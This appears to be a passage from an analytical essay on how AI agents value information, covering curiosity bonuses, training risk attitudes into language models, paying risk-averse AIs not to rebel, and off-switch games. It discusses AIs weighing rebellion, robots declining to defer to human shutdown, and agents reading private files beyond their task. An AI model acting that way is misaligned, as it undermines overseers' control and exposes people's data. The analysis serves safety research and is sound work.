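Both bonuses reward unusual reasoning, so the results don't show how a model would respond to an offer to look something up. Still, a designer could cap a bonus for looking in the same way. Suppose the agent can earn up to 100 from a task, and the bonus can be at most a quarter of the task reward it earns. An agent that earned less than 80 from the task would total less than 100 even with the full bonus, so the best policy never gives up more than 20 of task reward. The cap doesn't discourage a useless look that doesn't reduce task reward, and Lidayan and colleagues' proof that a bonus is harmless covers a different form of bonus.

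One side effect of the first bonus could help an agent seek useful information. In ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it stayed more confident in the right ones. An agent needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty to judge what a signal is worth. If it estimates that a ticket has a 90 per cent chance of winning when the true chance is 60 per cent, and it can swap the ticket for 50, it will pay only 5 to learn the result before deciding whether to swap, although that information is worth 20.

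Removing the bonus may not remove the agent's liking for information, which could persist as the preferences of Brown and Young's agents did. If the agent seeks information because it prefers to resolve uncertainty early, a bonus may never have been the cause.

### Training an attitude to risk

Besides measuring risk attitudes, Buchanan and Foster trained one into a model. They scored each investment as

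$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where μ is its expected return in per cent, σ its standard deviation and β the strength of risk aversion. They then adjusted Llama 3.1 8B until the gaps between its logits matched the gaps that a chosen β would produce. One version had a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and the other 0.0045. Offered a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 or 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 40, the first target favours the second investment and the second target favours the first.

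On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but both lie just outside the intervals calculated from the standard errors they report. The misses are too small to matter much in practice. Training also made both versions much less sensitive to an option's position on the menu. But the models gave only one-letter answers about investments, without reasoning first, and the experiment offered them no signals.

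Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether such training carries over to other kinds of decision. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character, gave it to a copy of each model, and trained the original to respond as the copy did. Across tests that changed the format of the decision, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Models trained directly on menus of gambles did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. But on two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

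All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. A designer who used this method to set risk attitude would therefore also shorten the agent's horizon and discourage it from seeking information whose benefits come later. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down good gambles near the point of indifference. Such caution can make otherwise useful information worthless if it leads the agent to choose the safe option whatever it learns.

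Setting risk attitude is a poor way to control information seeking, even when it works as intended. Greater risk aversion can raise or lower the value of a useful signal, and it doesn't remove Y's liking for knowledge. In the Epstein-Zin formula, raising risk aversion while holding the elasticity fixed can create a preference for early resolution.

### Risk-averse AIs with a taste for knowledge

Developers may have other reasons to make AIs risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation, proposes it as a defence against AIs whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Developers would pay such AIs to cooperate, and would train them to value each extra dollar less than the last so that small payments were enough. The recommended utility function is *constant absolute risk aversion*:

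$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where *w* is the AI's wealth and α is, for example, 0.01 per dollar. An AI with this function that gave a rebellion a 50 per cent chance of success would rather have a 51 per cent chance of being paid about $394, however much it could gain by rebelling.

This kind of risk aversion is compatible with expected utility, so an AI that had it would never refuse a free and useful signal where Good's theorem applies. But it might pay more or less for a signal than a risk-neutral agent would. With the usual ticket and a prize in dollars, a risk-neutral agent would pay $15 to see the draw, whether it could swap the ticket for $30 or for $70. The AI would pay $21 if it could swap the ticket for $30, and $13.90 if it could swap it for $70. These prices don't change as the AI gets richer, because with this utility function choices between gambles don't depend on wealth.

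Forethought wants to shape how AIs value resources, whatever else they value, and gives knowledge acquisition as an example of something they might value for its own sake. For an AI with both kinds of values, a fee that cancels its curiosity at first would be far too low after the AI had been paid for a while. Suppose knowing a useless fact gives the AI a fixed amount of utility, worth $8 to it when it has $100. It will pay $20 for the same fact when it has $200 and $48 when it has $300, because the money it gives up matters less to it.

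The calculation assumes that wealth doesn't affect how much the AI enjoys knowing, which might be false. Forethought recognises a similar problem with effort. People often work less hard for a dollar when they are rich, and the proposal is to train AIs whose willingness to work doesn't depend on their wealth. Developers would need to do the same for willingness to pay for knowledge.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that diminishing utility is needed to stop an AI from finishing a task and then using up the world's resources to check that it succeeded. But if the AI values success separately from its resources, diminishing utility could lead it to use more resources on checking, for the same reason as with useless facts. The more resources it has, the more it will give up for a check that raises its confidence by a given amount. A limit on the resources it may use for checking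 would be more reliable.

### Assistants that copy their users

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask whose risk attitude an AI should have. They distinguish proxies, which copy their users' attitudes, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes developers set or tightly constrain. In their example, Nate and Kate both like a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Each has an even chance of getting a table at the popular restaurant and is certain to get one at the other. Nate tries the popular restaurant, while Kate chooses the certain table.

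Suppose the popular restaurant is worth 100 to both Nate and Kate, the mediocre one 40 and no dinner 0, and an assistant can phone ahead to check whether the popular restaurant has a table. If Nate is risk-neutral, the call is worth 20 to him. If Kate squares the chance of the better outcome, like the pessimist with the ticket, it is worth 15 to her. But if the mediocre restaurant is worth only 30, the call is worth 15 to Nate and 17.50 to Kate. An assistant that copies a cautious user may therefore check either more or less than other assistants.

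Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to model risk attitude outside expected utility, because people's choices often violate it. An assistant that copied Kate's attitude would then sometimes refuse free and useful information, as the pessimist refused the free test. A developer who wanted assistants to always check before acting would have to override the user's attitude in those cases.

Copying a user's attitude to risk also doesn't copy their attitude to information. Someone who would rather not learn whether they carry a fatal gene may have an ordinary attitude to gambles. An assistant that knew only their attitude to gambles might order the test and tell them the result. Even the attitude to risk may be hard to copy, since Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's hypothetical choices don't predict their actual ones and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results.

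### Checking and asking

Designers want some kinds of information seeking, and asking a human before doing something risky is the clearest case. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this as a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth 100 if it is good for the human and −60 if it is bad, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. Acting has an expected value of 20, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always knows whether the action is good, waiting for the human's decision is worth 50, because the robot then acts only when the action is good. The decision therefore adds 30, and X would ask for it without any special liking for human advice.

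A robot would stop asking the human if it were too sure of itself, and human error makes this worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty never gains by deferring to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. In its example, if the human is wrong one time in ten, the robot asks only while it is less than about 84 per cent confident that the action is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

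If the designer penalises each look by 8 to curb curiosity, and counts a question to the human as a look, X stops asking once its confidence reaches 72 per cent. It then takes actions that have more than a one-in-four chance of being harmful. Questions to a supervisor should therefore carry no penalty, even if other looks do.

Curiosity would sometimes make a robot ask more. If Y gets its 8 only from hearing the human's decision, it keeps asking until its confidence reaches 97 per cent. If Y can also learn whether the action was good by taking it, the 8 gives it no extra reason to ask. With nobody available to ask, X acts when its confidence is at least 37.5 per cent, while Y needs only 32.5 per cent because it wants to see what happens.

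More information doesn't always produce more deference either. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI knows things the human doesn't. Letting the two communicate never lowers the payoff they can expect together, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less often. A designer who judged the channel by that payoff alone could miss the loss of control.

Cohen and colleagues keep exploration under human control in another way. At the start of each episode, their agent calculates how much it expects to learn if a human mentor takes over. The mentor takes over with a probability proportional to that amount, capped at one, and chooses every action in the episode. Expected information gain determines the probability of exploration, but the agent gets no reward for information gain and has no reason to seek it in its own episodes.

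The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum. The probability must therefore approach zero, but the agent can still occasionally ask the mentor to take over, forever. If the probability were 1/*n* in episode *n*, for example, the mentor would take over about five times in the first 100 episodes and ten times in the first 10,000. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Their agent needs far too much computation to build, since it must consider models of the whole world, and it may never discover strategies that the mentor wouldn't try.

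### Whether to remove the drive

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a capable agent can investigate without curiosity, designers could remove an intrinsic drive without losing anything useful. This holds for Y, which values usefulness correctly and then adds 8, but not for every agent that buys unusable signals.

Suppose agent Z counts only half of a signal's usefulness but adds 8 for having the information. When a signal is worth 16, the two errors cancel and Z pays 16. If the designer removes the 8, Z will pay only 12.50 for a useful draw worth 25. Some real systems resemble Z. Nuijten and de Vries's planners missed a valuable cue when they had no separate reward for information, and the agents that Engländer and colleagues studied left complete solutions unopened.

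Y and Z both pay 8 for the unusable draw, but Y pays 33 for the useful one and Z pays 20.50, so only the price of the useful draw distinguishes them. The designer should therefore measure both prices before removing anything, and if the agent is Z, first teach it to recognise what signals are worth.

The argument against leaving the drive in place is that nothing in the task limits it. If a database holds 1,000 records that have no bearing on the agent's work, and the agent loses 2 points for each one it reads, X reads none of them. Y reads them all, loses 2,000 points, and would do the same with the next database. In a small, closed world, an agent that likes information eventually runs out of things to learn, but an agent connected to the internet won't. This seems the stronger argument for an agent that works unattended and can read many sources at a small penalty, provided that the designer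 has checked that the agent still seeks useful information without the drive.

An agent without curiosity will still look at anything useful enough. X would give up as many as 25 points to read a private file if the contents were that useful, so a fee of 8 wouldn't stop it. If the agents in the July security incident had a purely instrumental motive, removing curiosity would have changed nothing. If reading a file would do 100 points of harm to someone else, the designer should either block access or charge both X and Y the full 100, plus Y's additional 8.
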